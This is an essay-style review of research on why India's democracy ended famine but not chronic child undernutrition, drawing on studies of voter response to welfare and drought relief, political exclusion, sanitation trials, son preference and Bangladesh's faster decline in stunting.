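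This view fits some of India's record on nutrition. The government's free grain is visible to everyone who receives it, but wasting has hardly fallen. Better drains might do more for some children with wasting, but households couldn't tell which illnesses the drains had prevented. Still, Sri Lanka's food subsidies suggest that direct help is not always the worse choice, and grain immediately helps a household that cannot afford enough food.

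### Jobs, ration cards and roads in West Bengal

If voters mainly reward benefits they can trace to a politician, their votes should respond more to some government programmes than others. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, tested this in 89 villages in West Bengal. They surveyed 2,402 households in 2004 and again in 2011, and asked which local government programmes each had benefited from. Some benefits went to individual households, such as jobs on public works, toilets and the cards that entitle poor families to subsidised grain. Others, mainly roads, served the whole village.

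The researchers also held a private ballot. Each head of household marked a party's symbol on a slip of paper in a corner of the room, folded it and put it in a box with other slips. The Left Front's share of these ballots broadly followed its share in state elections, with a correlation of 0.57.

The table gives the change in support for the party in control of the village council when a household received more benefits (one standard deviation more, in each case):

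| Method | Personal benefits | Roads and irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing households in 2011 | up 2 points | down 1 point |
| Predicting benefits from the size of programmes in other villages | up 13 points | down 8 points |
| Following the same households from 2004 to 2011 | up 3 points | down 2 points |

The second method is meant to account for politicians directing benefits to particular voters. A council may give more to people whose support it is afraid of losing, which would make the benefits look less effective than they are. None of the falls in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 8-point figure has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the second method could have missed a real reward for roads. The third method is more precise and provides better evidence that voters did not reward roads.

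Politicians seemed to know this. When an independent commission redrew constituency boundaries in 2006, some villages moved to constituencies with closer elections. Where a rival party ran the council in one of these villages, higher authorities cut personal benefits by 1.32 standard deviations relative to villages that had not moved. Spending on roads and irrigation did not change in response. Only two villages in the sample had both moved to a closer contest and had a council run by a rival party, so this result is very weak evidence on its own.

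These results give Mani and Mukand less support than they first appear to, because the roads were visible. Bardhan and colleagues thought households were unlikely to have forgotten them, since most local roads have a permanent sign giving the date of construction and the council's role. Even households that said they had benefited from a road did not reward the council for it.

Bardhan and colleagues blame clientelism, in which politicians give personal benefits in return for support. A party can refuse a job or a ration card to someone it thinks voted for its rival, but it cannot keep her off a public road.

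Levitt and Snyder found the opposite among American voters in an earlier study. An extra $100 per person in spending that included local infrastructure raised the incumbent's vote by 2 per cent, while the same amount in direct payments to individuals reduced it by 0.2 per cent. Most direct payments in the United States follow strict rules, so a member of Congress cannot withdraw them or take much credit for them.

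Visibility may still play a part. Voters can learn from a sign who built a road, but not whether another council would have built a better one, and they care about that comparison in Mani and Mukand's model. They can't make the comparison from a ration card either, yet ration cards apparently did win votes. In West Bengal, at least, the power to withhold a benefit seems to matter more than voters' ability to judge it.

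This implies that a ration card can win votes whether or not the child in the household grows. Bardhan and colleagues did not measure children's growth or estimate how many votes the cards alone won, since the cards were only one part of the personal benefits, and a smaller part than public works jobs. Clientelism would discourage drains, clinics and clean public water supplies, but it need not discourage everything that improves nutrition, because some things that protect children from illness, such as toilets, can also be personal benefits.

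### Rain, relief and elections

During a drought, voters can see both the harvest and the government's response. In 2003 Jagdish Shettigar, a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party, claimed that voters would not punish a government for a bad monsoon but would punish it for managing one badly. Cole, Healy and Werker tested his claim in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (2012), using 21,532 contests in Indian state elections between 1977 and 1999.

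They found that harvests were best when monsoon rainfall was about one standard deviation above a district's mean. For each standard deviation away from this optimum, the value of the harvest fell by 5.4 per cent and the ruling party or coalition lost 3.25 percentage points of the vote. A quarter of the contests were decided by 5.26 points or less, so a party could easily lose seats because of bad weather.

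State governments responded to such a shock by raising disaster relief by about 19 per cent. The average increase won back only roughly half a point, or about a seventh of the votes lost to the weather. Doubling the increase would have won back about a quarter. Shettigar was therefore right that voters reward good management, but wrong that they overlook the rain.

It may be reasonable for voters to punish a government for bad weather. Cole and colleagues explain that a farmer whose income has fallen may not know how much of the loss came from poor rain and how much from poor government. The farmer then has some reason to suspect the government, as in Mani and Mukand's model. But voters may also just be blaming whoever is in charge, and the election results are consistent with both explanations.

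Only the last monsoon before an election affected the vote, which is harder to explain as careful judgement by voters. Poor rain a year earlier made no difference, and voters did not reward relief given in that earlier year. Governments seem to have noticed, as they gave more generous relief in election years, although the difference was not statistically clear.

If voters apply the same short memory to nutrition, a government has little to gain from reducing stunting. A child's height at age four reflects her nourishment since before birth, so a programme that begins early in a five-year term shows its full effect only around the next election. Voters may not learn of it even then. The national survey had no round between 2005–06 and 2015–16, a period that included the general elections of 2009 and 2014.

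The study has limits as evidence about famine. Relief figures were available only for whole states, and governments that spend more on relief may be better in other ways that voters also like. More importantly, no famine on the scale of Bengal's occurred in those years, and voters' response to an ordinary bad monsoon cannot show how they would treat a government that let hundreds of thousands of people starve. Voters who reward relief modestly might still punish famine severely, but the study does not prove that ministers feared such punishment.

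States spent an average of only 10.3 rupees per person on disaster relief, or about 32 US cents, which is too little to have taken much money away from nutrition. This also casts doubt on Mani and Mukand's suggestion that India's success against famine is closely connected to its failure against malnutrition because famine relief and nutrition compete for resources. Relief could still have competed for the attention of ministers and officials, especially in a drought year.

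### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared natural disasters, government spending and election returns in the United States. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage, so the country was losing a great deal by spending too little on it.

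Relief also won votes in Mexico, where the government made drought payments to areas whose rainfall fell below a fixed threshold. *Voter Response to Natural Disaster Aid* (2014) measured the effect by comparing places on either side of the threshold. Such places should be alike in most other respects, so this is stronger evidence than comparing generous governments with less generous ones. It also suggests that aid can win votes without clientelism, because rainfall determined which areas qualified.

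Much of the work against undernutrition resembles disaster preparedness. Clean water prevents illness, and parents are unlikely to credit a politician for an illness their child never had. But a flood may be decades away, while small children in Indian villages often have diarrhoea. If the council installed a new pump, a mother might notice within a year that her children were ill less often. Indian voters may therefore not be as indifferent to clean water as American voters are to flood defences.

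Drèze and Sen credit democratic pressure with keeping India's famine relief system ready between droughts, when someone has to maintain grain stocks and plan relief works. The same American finding raises a question about this explanation, because if Indian voters are like American ones, they reward the relief they can easily see and ignore the preparation. Other things may have kept the system ready, such as the written rules inherited from the Famine Codes and the government's use of its grain stocks to steady prices. Frequent droughts would also have given officials regular practice.

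None of these researchers tested whether voters would reward a government for better-nourished children. A study could tell randomly selected voters, shortly before an election, how much stunting had changed in their district and what the government had done about it, and compare their votes with those of neighbours who weren't told. Even if this information made no difference, voters might still reward more tangible benefits, such as the school meals and grain entitlements that Indian law later guaranteed, because parents can credit the government with a school lunch without having heard of stunting.

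## The view that undernourished people have votes but little power

A farm labourer and a newspaper owner each have one vote, but the owner has many other ways to influence a government. Drèze thinks inequalities like this explain why everyday hunger lasts. People often say that India lacks the "political will" to end it. Drèze replies that this doesn't explain why the will is lacking when, in a democracy, it is supposed to come from voters, a great many of whom have good reason to demand better nutrition.

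### The circle of exclusion

Drèze rated India's formal institutions highly by world standards in 2004. Indians voted at a higher rate than Americans, dozens of parties sat in the lower house of parliament, and disadvantaged groups had reserved seats. He instead blamed poverty, lack of schooling and discrimination for keeping most people from doing much more than vote. About 60 per cent turned out for parliamentary elections, but only "a tiny minority" took an informed and continuing part in politics. He thought most voters could not clearly tell the parties' programmes apart.

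His examples from village life show how little power a vote can bring. Some people hold a ration card but do not know how much grain it lets them buy, or at what price. Labourers have not heard of the legal minimum wage. Tuberculosis patients go to a public health centre and are given cough syrup. People like these may vote at every election and still not know when an official has cheated them.

Drèze describes a vicious circle of exclusion and elitism. Poor people have little part in politics, so governments neglect their needs. Poor people therefore stay hungry and unschooled, which keeps them out of politics.

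The idea goes back to B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and came from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. He warned that when the constitution took effect on 26 January 1950, Indians were "going to enter into a life of contradictions", equal in politics but unequal in social and economic life. Ambedkar wanted every future government to work towards what he called economic democracy. Governments have a duty to do so under the constitution's Directive Principles, one of which covers nutrition, but courts cannot enforce these principles directly. Drèze thinks this vision of democracy was forgotten soon after independence.

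Drèze himself reports that schooling spread fairly quickly in the 1990s, although a circle like this should hold back every service that poor people need. Meanwhile, public spending on health fell from an already low level of about 1 per cent of national income, infant mortality declined more slowly, and vaccination rates later dropped in some states. Poor people had no more political influence over schools than over clinics. Drèze's explanation is that Indians had come to see a village school as every child's right, but did not yet see health care that way. This suggests that public expectations matter as well as power.

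### How preventable deaths come to seem normal

Expectations are central to the anthropologist Akhil Gupta's explanation. In *Red Tape* (2012), he argues that exclusion from politics cannot explain India's poverty, because poor Indians take an active part in democracy and governments claim to rule on their behalf. *National Poverty and Global Poverty in the Age of Neoliberalism* makes the same argument, noting that many of India's two million elected office-holders are poor. Yet Gupta estimates, in a "very crude calculation", that malnutrition and illness have left India's population about 140 million smaller than it should be, which he translates into more than 2 million early deaths a year. He asks why the press and the opposition parties, which Sen credits with raising the alarm about famine, have not done the same for these deaths.

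Part of his answer is that a rate starts to look natural if it stays the same for long enough. He takes this idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about how governments use statistics to manage populations. India's poverty rate changed little in the first five decades after independence, and Gupta thinks officials came to accept it as normal. They had once accepted slow economic growth in the same way, and worried only when it fell below about 3.5 per cent a year. After the reforms of the 1990s, they came to expect 6 to 8 per cent.

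Expectations about poverty did not rise as much. P. Chidambaram, then finance minister, told the BBC that India could wipe out poverty by 2040. Gupta pointed out that very few of the poorest people alive at the time would live to see that year. He thought such a promise could sound ambitious only to people who took mass poverty for granted. Low expectations also sustain neglect in one version of Mani and Mukand's model, but those are voters' expectations, while Gupta is mainly concerned with those of officials and other members of the elite.

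Gupta also blames the way officials work. He did most of his fieldwork in Uttar Pradesh in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and one of his examples is a camp where destitute old people applied for pensions. He found the officials indifferent to the arbitrary results of their own procedures, though not necessarily callous. He calls this structural violence, meaning harm that institutions cause through their normal workings, without any single culprit.

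*Red Tape by Akhil Gupta*, a review of the book in Society and Space, questions whether the results are arbitrary, since Dalits (members of the scheduled castes), tribal people, Muslims and widows are especially likely to be poor. Gupta and the reviewer may both be right. A clerk may turn down applicants almost at random, but his mistakes harm only the poor because well-off families do not need the pension.

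Gupta goes further and calls these deaths a form of killing, because governments could prevent them but do not. His explanation does not depend on whether that word is fair, which is a moral question.

### Who is undernourished

In March 2025 Mallikarjun Kharge, the Congress party president, asked in parliament for stunting rates by caste and social group. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's reply, *Disparities in Child Stunting Across Population Groups* (2025), used the 2019–21 survey. Newer figures by caste and social group were not yet out in June 2026, when officials told The Pioneer that a detailed report on the 2023–24 survey would follow the fact sheets.

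| Group | Children under five who were stunted, 2019–21 |
|---|---|
| Poorest fifth of the population | 46.1% |
| Scheduled tribes (officially listed indigenous groups) | 40.9% |
| Scheduled castes (Dalits) | 39.2% |
| Other backward classes (other disadvantaged castes) | 34.8% |
| Richest fifth of the population | 22.9% |
| All children | 35.5% |

Children in the poorest fifth were twice as likely to be stunted as those in the richest. The differences by caste and tribe were smaller. Even among the scheduled tribes, the stunting rate was only 5.4 percentage points above the national average. The reply gave no separate rate for the higher castes, and a comparison with them would probably have shown a larger gap.

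Conditions in some places are much worse than these averages. Drèze describes a survey of 21 randomly chosen households in a hamlet of the Bhuiya community in Palamau, one of the districts worst hit by the drought of 1966–67. Twenty said they regularly skipped meals. Most lived on wild spinach and a wild root, with some broken rice on lucky days.

Still, stunting is too common for poverty and low caste to explain all of it. If each fifth of the population had the same number of children, the poorest fifth would contain about 26 per cent of all stunted children and the richest about 13 per cent. Poor families tend to have more children, so the true gap is wider, but most stunted children live outside the poorest fifth. Even in the richest fifth, the stunting rate was ten times the rate expected among healthy children. Many families in the richest fifth have modest means, but they are not the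 people Drèze means when he writes about exclusion.

The difference between the sexes depends on the measure. In 2023–24 the same share of men and women, 19.7 per cent, were too thin. But 57 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 were anaemic in 2019–21 (Bajeli-Datt 2026, *NFHS-6 shows remarkable transformation in healthcare under Modi government, says Nadda*). Menstruation and pregnancy make anaemia more common among women everywhere, so unequal treatment need not explain all of this. Between 1992–93 and 1998–99, the share of small children who were underweight fell by 7 percentage points among urban boys but only 3 among rural girls, though this comparison combines the effects of sex and place.

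Infants cannot vote, and their mothers may not control the family's food. In many Indian households a young wife cooks for everyone and eats last, while her husband or mother-in-law decides what to buy. Purnima Menon, a nutrition researcher, said in The Wire's *India's Growth Story Has a Child Nutrition Problem* that women's education and living conditions matter enormously for children's growth, partly because many children in South Asia are born too small. She also said that children under two depend on someone with the time and patience to feed them. Even in a prosperous household, a young mother can lack both time and influence, which may be one reason stunting is common among richer families too. If so, part of the imbalance of power is inside the home, where a change of government has little immediate effect.

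### What poor voters do with power

Poor Indians vote much more than rich and educated people do, according to *Akhil Gupta, Red Tape* (2015), a French review of Gupta's book. The worst-off regions also have many seats in parliament. In *Development in transition* (2026), Goyal and Acharya report that the large states of the Indo-Gangetic plains do substantially worse in the latest national survey than the southern states. Two of the plains states, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, elect 120 of the 543 members of the lower house.

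Lower-caste voters in Uttar Pradesh have also brought their own parties to power since Gupta did his fieldwork. The reviewer in Society and Space asked whether this had reduced poverty among the parties' supporters. Stunting in the state fell by about 10 percentage points between the last two national surveys, one of the larger declines that The Wire lists. But the two parties the reviewer mentions, the Samajwadi Party and the Bahujan Samaj Party, were in opposition by then. Their time in office may have had delayed effects, but the recent decline is weak evidence of them.

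Village elections provide a better test, because control of local spending shifted at different times in different places. Foster and Rosenzweig (2022), in *Democratization, Elite Capture and Economic Development*, followed 253 Indian villages from 1971 to 1999. Before a village had an elected council, a headman usually ran it. He was typically the largest landowner or that landowner's relative. As states passed laws requiring elected councils, landless people gained an equal vote on how the village spent its public money.

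Foster and Rosenzweig first worked out which kinds of spending benefited each class, then looked at how the pattern changed after elections:

| Spending | Who gains, and the evidence | Change after elections where a large majority was landless |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | Landowners. A fully irrigated plot would rent for about 50% more than the same farmer's dry plot, but uses hardly any more labour | Less |
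| Secondary schools | Landowners. Secondary schooling went with about 12% higher farm profits per acre, but no clear rise in labourers' wages | Less |
| Electricity | Mainly landowners. In villages with power, 68% of landed households were connected and 42% of landless ones | Less |
| Employment programmes | Landless people, because extra jobs push up wages. Landowners who hire labour have to pay more | More |

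Where landowners were the majority, elections had the opposite effect. To separate the effect of elections from other changes in a village, Foster and Rosenzweig used the timing of the state laws, which no single village controlled. They also found that in mainly landless villages, elections narrowed the consumption gap between households with and without land.

This is good evidence against the idea that poor people's votes count for nothing. The landless could change what their village spent money on without first becoming educated or prosperous. But the result also supports part of Drèze's argument, because India had held national elections throughout the period and they had not been enough to end landowners' control of local spending. Local elections also moved money away from the landless in villages where they were a minority.

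The study did not measure nutrition, so it is unknown whether their children grew any better. Higher wages increase a labourer's entitlement to food. However, elections in mainly landless villages also reduced enrolment in public schools. The choice makes sense for people who see no return from schooling in their wages, but Drèze says lack of education is one of the things that keep the poor out of politics. Poor voters may therefore raise their own incomes in a way that prolongs the circle for their children.

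Health care is harder to fit into this conflict between classes. In Foster and Rosenzweig's model, a health centre is equally useful to everyone in the village. In practice, a landowner can more easily pay for a private doctor, so he may want a public clinic less than others do. But he has less reason to oppose a clinic than a programme that raises his wage bill.

### Why powerless famine victims get help

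Famine victims are also poor and powerless. Many of the dead in Bengal were landless labourers, and people much like them took jobs on the relief works in later droughts. If lack of power were the only reason governments neglect everyday hunger, they would be expected to neglect famine too.

Rulers may help the starving because they fear them. The historian Sunil Amrith (2008), in *Food and Welfare in India, c. 1900–1950*, writes that the colonial state, like earlier rulers, stepped in during food crises to prevent disorder and social collapse. Stunted children pose no such threat. This explanation fits the nineteenth century, when Indians could not vote out their rulers. It explains relief after independence less well, and in 1943 any fear of disorder was too weak to make the Bengal government declare a famine.

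Hungry people also leave their villages for towns, where they beg, spread disease and are noticed by influential people. A government might open relief works in the countryside to keep them there. But in the Madras famine of the 1870s, Sir Richard Temple, whom the British sent to manage relief, refused people paid work within ten miles of their homes, as the journalist Mridula Chari recounts in *Famished*. Those who did get work received 450 grams of rice a day. In 1943, destitute people arrived in Calcutta, but the villages of Bengal still did not get adequate relief. The rationing system served city workers, whose labour Britain needed for the war.

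Seeing hungry people nearby seems to move private citizens to help. When the government shut down the country in March 2020 because of Covid-19, millions of people lost their work and had no money for food. Groups in the big cities quickly organised food deliveries to stranded people, although Chari notes that this help was temporary.

Shame before outsiders can push a government to spend less on famine relief or more. Temple had spent heavily on an earlier famine in 1873–74, when only 23 people reportedly died of hunger, and The Economist accused him of leading Indians to think "it is the duty of the Government to keep them alive". He learned to spend less. By the twentieth century, preventing starvation had become a test of a government's right to rule. Amrith describes how Indian critics used the colonial state's statistics against it, and how independent India took pride in having no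 major famine. An elected government that allowed one would have looked no better than the British.

The same critics, including Dadabhai Naoroji, also attacked the British over everyday poverty, deliberately turning attention to it from famine. Chronic hunger could evidently embarrass a foreign government, but it seems to have embarrassed India's own governments less. In March 2021 an opposition member asked in parliament about India's falling rank in the Global Hunger Index. Parshottam Rupala, a junior agriculture minister, replied that Indian villagers feed sweet porridge to stray dogs that have just given birth, and that "we should not pay attention to some outsider" who says Indian children are hungry.

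Officials who feel ashamed of a starvation death may also deny it. In 2017 an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand died after eight days without food. Local authorities had cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar, the national identity system. The state later said she had died of malaria. Denial works for a single death, as it did in Orissa, but it would be much harder to sustain if thousands of people died within a few months.

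Sympathy from people who are not hungry is a more promising explanation. Gandhi argued that Indians could be one nation only if each of them felt a stranger's starvation as their own, and Amrith traces how appeals like this asked people with food to feel responsible for those without. Indian states with more newspaper readers gave more disaster relief, which is consistent with this explanation, since most readers were presumably well fed. But newspapers could also have helped the victims hold politicians to account, so the pattern does not show that sympathy was the cause.

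If sympathy is the reason, people must feel it more readily for a family ruined by drought than for one that is poor every year. Gupta believes governments would act much more urgently if they regarded the poor as victims of a natural disaster. People can see that a drought is nobody's fault, and relief ends when the rains return. Chronic poverty is easier to blame on the poor, and helping them may mean paying for decades. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that everyday hunger persists because of who suffers it. The same labourer is hungry in both cases, and the difference is how suddenly she became hungry, which is Drèze and Sen's original explanation.

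Supporters of the power view can reply that powerful people lose less by helping in a drought. In ordinary years landowners have reason to oppose public jobs, because these can raise farm wages. Foster and Rosenzweig cite an experiment in which researchers created temporary jobs in randomly chosen Indian villages, and farm wages rose in the main growing season. During a drought there is little farm work, so landowners can let their labourers join the relief works without having to compete for workers. Landowning farmers may also need help themselves, as they did in the worst-hit villages of Bihar in 1967. A government that opens relief works during a drought therefore faces less opposition from the people who usually influence it.

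This view could explain why India offered paid work to the poor during droughts long before it did so every year. It does much less to explain the lack of clean water and drains, which do not raise anyone's wage bill and would also protect landowners' children from diarrhoea.

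## The view that undernutrition is harder to prevent than famine

A government could want to end everyday hunger and still fail, because no remedy for it acts as quickly as relief works do in a drought. In the foreword to Drèze and Sen's 1989 book, Lal Jayawardena, who directed the institute that sponsored it, warned that there was "no instant remedy" for persistent hunger. If the lack of a quick remedy is the main reason for India's record, then India solved the easier problem first, and newspapers, voters and landowners matter much less than the last three explanations suggest.

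### The two tasks

Relief works have to support people only until the next harvest, and those who need the wage come forward themselves.

Preventing undernutrition has to start before a child is conceived, because thin women tend to have small babies. It then has to continue through what nutritionists call the first 1,000 days, from conception until about the child's second birthday.

| | Famine relief | Preventing undernutrition |
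|---|---|---|
| Who needs help | People who turn up for hard work at low pay | Young women, then mothers and small children, many of whom do not know they need help |
| What they need | Money for food | Enough weight in pregnancy, a varied diet after six months, few infections, and someone with time to feed the child |
| How long it takes | Until the next harvest | About 1,000 days for each child, with some 25 million births a year |
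| Who has to act | Officials and grain traders | Health workers, childcare workers, water and sanitation departments, and the family |
| What happens if a service stops for a week | Labourers complain or leave | Often nobody notices |

Famine relief also has a lower standard to meet. It succeeds if people survive, even if they are thin when the drought ends and their children never catch up in height.

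### Thin mothers and favoured sons

For years nobody knew how many Indian women were underweight when they became pregnant, because India had no national system for monitoring health in pregnancy. Researchers instead used the figure for all women aged 15 to 49, which was 35.5 per cent in 2005–06. Coffey (2015), in *Is maternal health in India worse than we thought?*, explained that this was too low because Indian women have most of their children between the ages of 18 and 25, when they are also most likely to be underweight. She adjusted the survey data to match pregnant women in age and other characteristics, and estimated that 42.2 per cent of Indian women were underweight at the start of pregnancy, compared with 16.5 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, although Africans were poorer on average.

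Women in both regions gained only about 7 kilograms during pregnancy, while American guidelines recommend at least 12.5 kilograms for women who start out underweight. The average Indian woman weighed less at the end of her pregnancy than the average African woman did at the beginning.

Coffey thinks the likely causes are infection and the low position of young wives, who are often expected to "keep quiet, work hard and eat little". A government can deliver food to these women's households, but it has little control over who eats it.

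Parents also treat their children unequally. In *Why Are Indian Children so Short?*, Jayachandran and Pande (2017) used data on more than 168,000 children and attributed the height gap between later-born Indian and African children to a preference for eldest sons. In an earlier version (2015), they reported three patterns that fit this explanation. Firstborn Indians are taller than firstborn Africans only if they are boys. A later-born Indian boy is taller than his African counterpart only if he is his parents' first son. Indian girls without an older brother are the furthest behind, presumably because their parents have more children than they wanted in the hope of a son, which leaves less to spend on each.

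Jayachandran and Pande also found that height falls more steeply with birth order in Indian regions and religions with a stronger preference for sons. By their rough calculation, the steeper fall in India than in Africa explains over half of the height gap between them. *Living with mother alone* (2025) reports that Indian girls are less likely to be stunted than Indian boys. This is compatible with Jayachandran and Pande's explanation because boys are also more often stunted in Africa, and they compare Indian girls with African girls.

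### Open defecation

In 2005–06, 55 per cent of Indian households had no toilet and used fields or other open ground. Children who live among human waste keep swallowing germs from it. Repeated infection can damage the gut so that a child absorbs less of her food, even if she never has obvious diarrhoea.

In *How Much International Variation in Child Height Can Sanitation Explain?*, Spears (2013) compared 140 national surveys from 65 developing countries. Differences in open defecation alone accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in children's average height. The number of people defecating in the open per square kilometre accounted for 65 per cent, which makes sense if the danger comes from neighbours. Indian children were about as short as the general trend would predict from the country's sanitation. In a later version of the paper, Spears estimated that with African levels of sanitation,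 Indian children would gain at least enough height to close the gap with African children.

Comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of open defecation, since a country that gets rid of it usually improves many other things too. Spears's estimate explains all of the gap with Africa and Jayachandran and Pande's explains more than half, so the two effects cannot be entirely separate. Bad sanitation can make a mother thin before it affects her child, as Spears suggests, and a family that favours its eldest son may also be slower to take a sick daughter to a doctor.

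Experiments are a better guide to what a government could achieve, and their results have been disappointing. Three trials in rural Bangladesh, Kenya and Zimbabwe together covered more than 18,000 children. Some families received chlorine for their drinking water, a better latrine and a place to wash their hands with soap. Others received food supplements and advice on feeding, and some received both. The Bangladesh trial, reported in *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018), randomly divided 5,551 pregnant women in 720 clusters among seven groups.

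Cumming, Arnold and colleagues (2019) report in *The implications of three major new trials for the effect of water* that none of the water and sanitation packages made children taller, either alone or in addition to the food. In Bangladesh, diarrhoea fell by 40 per cent from an already low level, but the children grew no better.

The trials changed conditions only in the child's house or compound, so most neighbours lived as before. In Kenya, researchers found fewer germs in chlorinated drinking water but no fewer on children's hands. *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene* (Humphrey, Mbuya and colleagues, 2019), which reports the Zimbabwe trial, acknowledges that the theory linking germs to growth may be wrong, or that the package may have been too weak to test it. *Thresholds of socio-economic and environmental conditions necessary to escape from childhood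 malnutrition* (Husseini, Darboe and colleagues, 2018), a study of families in one Gambian village, supports the second possibility. It concludes that normal growth requires far better hygiene than any of the three trials achieved.

If neighbours' open defecation is the problem, a programme should work better when it covers a whole village. Cameron, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *The dirty business of eliminating open defecation*, analysed trials of village-wide programmes in India, Indonesia, Mali and Tanzania. In the Indian trial, which covered 80 villages in Madhya Pradesh, a facilitator visited once to persuade people to stop defecating in the open, and the government subsidised toilets. Households without a toilet of their own were 24 percentage points more likely to get one in the programme villages. But open defecation fell by only about a tenth, and children were 0.04 standard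 deviations taller, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

That result does not rule out a useful benefit. The margin of error was about 0.23 standard deviations either way, and the villages had been in the programme for only six months on average. In Mali, where facilitators returned every month for a year, children gained a little under 0.2 standard deviations.

Cameron and colleagues argue that children benefit only after at least half of a village's households have toilets, and that they then gain about 0.3 standard deviations in height, or nearly a centimetre for a girl of 18 months. With the spread of heights assumed earlier, the same gain for every child would have reduced India's stunting rate in 2005–06 from 48 to about 41 per cent. However, the estimate of 0.3 for India and Indonesia relies on differences between villages that existed before the programme began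 and were not randomly assigned.

The most encouraging Indian result comes from Ahmednagar district in Maharashtra, where Hammer and Spears (2016), in *Village sanitation and child health*, found that a sanitation programme raised children's height by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, or about 1.3 centimetres for a four-year-old. They warned that the district may have been especially likely to show a large effect.

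Building toilets is also easier than getting people to use them. In a trial in Odisha, many more households gained access to a toilet, but open defecation continued, according to *The Knowledge Base for Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal Targets*. Coffey attributes part of the reluctance to use toilets to ideas about purity and the legacy of untouchability, which lead villagers to reject latrines they could afford.

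These results are good evidence that undernutrition is harder to prevent than famine. In 2019 Cumming, Spears and 20 co-authors wrote that the causes of stunting "remain remarkably poorly understood". By contrast, officials have known the main steps of famine relief since 1880.

### Why extra food or income does little alone

Open defecation may be one reason why India's economic growth has done so little for children's height. In Spears's data, a doubling of income per head was associated with a height gain of about 0.25 standard deviations in a country with no open defecation, but the predicted gain at India's 2005 level of open defecation was only 0.03. For a girl of 18 months, those gains are 7 millimetres and less than 1 millimetre. Spears is cautious about reading this as cause and effect, but a child whose gut absorbs food badly would probably benefit less from a richer family's meals.

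Open defecation also helps to explain stunting among the well-off. Spears looked at an elite of about 2.5 per cent of Indian children, whose families had a flush toilet, a refrigerator and a car or motorcycle, and whose mothers had been to secondary school. These children were still shorter than the international standard, and 7 per cent of households in their neighbourhoods defecated in the open.

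Extra food also has a limited effect. The supplements in the three trials produced only modest gains in height, although families used them faithfully for many months. Part of the damage occurs before birth. Indian girls born this year will mostly have their children in the 2040s, so today's stunting will affect another generation even if every programme works perfectly from now on.

No single cause of undernutrition seems large enough that removing it would bring the rate down quickly. Among Indian children who were alike in other recorded respects, *Living with mother alone* found that those with underweight mothers had 28 per cent higher odds of stunting than those without. If 35 per cent of the other children were stunted, about 41 per cent of the children with underweight mothers would be. Fourth and later children had odds 36 per cent higher than firstborns, and children of mothers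 with higher education had odds 23 per cent lower than those whose mothers had no schooling. These are associations, so removing a risk might reduce stunting less than the figures imply.

*Impact of a package of health, nutrition, psychosocial support, and WaSH interventions* (Taneja, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Delhi that combined health care, food, psychological support, clean water and hygiene. The trial enrolled 13,500 married women aged 18 to 30 in poor and middle-income neighbourhoods, according to *Benefit–cost analysis of an integrated package of interventions during preconception* (2025). Women were randomly assigned to receive either the package or ordinary care for up to 18 months before pregnancy. Those who became pregnant were randomly assigned a second time, to determine whether they and their babies would receive the package from then until the child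 was two.

*Implementation research to scale up the women and infants integrated interventions* (2026) reports that the full package substantially reduced both low birthweight and stunting. This weakens the claim that nobody knows how to prevent undernutrition. A remedy exists, at least for city neighbourhoods like these, but it takes about three years and a great many visits per child.

### Services that must work every day

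The remaining difficulty is delivering the package outside a trial. Researchers supervised the Delhi trial closely, while a national programme would depend on ordinary health and childcare workers. The 2026 paper describes a plan to try this in the northern state of Himachal Pradesh over 36 months, starting in one part of a district and then expanding. According to the paper, there is little evidence on how a government could run the package on a large scale, and India's national programmes pay little attention to women before pregnancy. A newly married woman who is too thin has no reason to visit a clinic, so a health worker has to find her.

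Existing services have often failed at simpler tasks. In a 2007 survey cited by Coffey, fewer than 30 per cent of Indian women had received any extra food from the government during their last pregnancy. In Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, where about a quarter of India's pregnant women live, the share was below 10 per cent. Down To Earth argued in June 2026 that better execution might now help small children more than bigger budgets would.

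Weak administration does more damage when a child depends on several services. Suppose a child grows normally only if five things go right, including her mother's weight and her own diet, and each goes right for four children in five. If the failures are unrelated, all five go right for only about 33 per cent of children. Fixing one of them completely raises the share to only about 41 per cent. The example is too strict, because real children can grow normally without some of these things, but it shows why a good programme can have a small effect.

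Relief works can fail at fewer points than programmes to prevent undernutrition. Their failures also become obvious quickly, because hundreds of labourers turn up and find no work or no pay.

### Bangladesh and Brazil

The difficulty of preventing undernutrition does not fully explain India's slow progress, because Bangladesh, a similarly poor country, has progressed faster. Its stunting rate fell from 41.9 per cent in 2012 to 28.0 per cent in 2019, according to *Trends and factors contributing to changes in childhood stunting in Bangladesh*. That is about 2 percentage points a year, roughly twice India's average pace since 2005–06.

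A straight line between the Indian surveys of 2005–06 and 2015–16 puts India at about 42 per cent in 2012 as well. The two countries therefore started level, and Bangladesh was poorer. India had reached 35.5 per cent by 2019–21 and was still at 29.3 per cent in 2023–24, more than four years behind Bangladesh. Bangladesh did not start with an easier problem either. In the figures Drèze used in 2004, only Bangladesh and one other country had a larger share of underweight newborns than India.

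Mothers' education was among the main factors associated with the fall in undernutrition in Bangladesh. The calculation divides the fall among measured characteristics, so it cannot prove what caused it. Still, governments know how to build schools for girls. Toilets were another difference, since most households in the Bangladeshi study area already had access to one before the sanitation trial began.

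Bangladesh's progress shows that a poor and crowded South Asian country could reduce undernutrition faster than India did. This is not evidence of stronger democratic feedback, since Bangladesh's elections in those years were less competitive than India's. As in China, much of the progress must have had causes other than politicians' fear of losing office.

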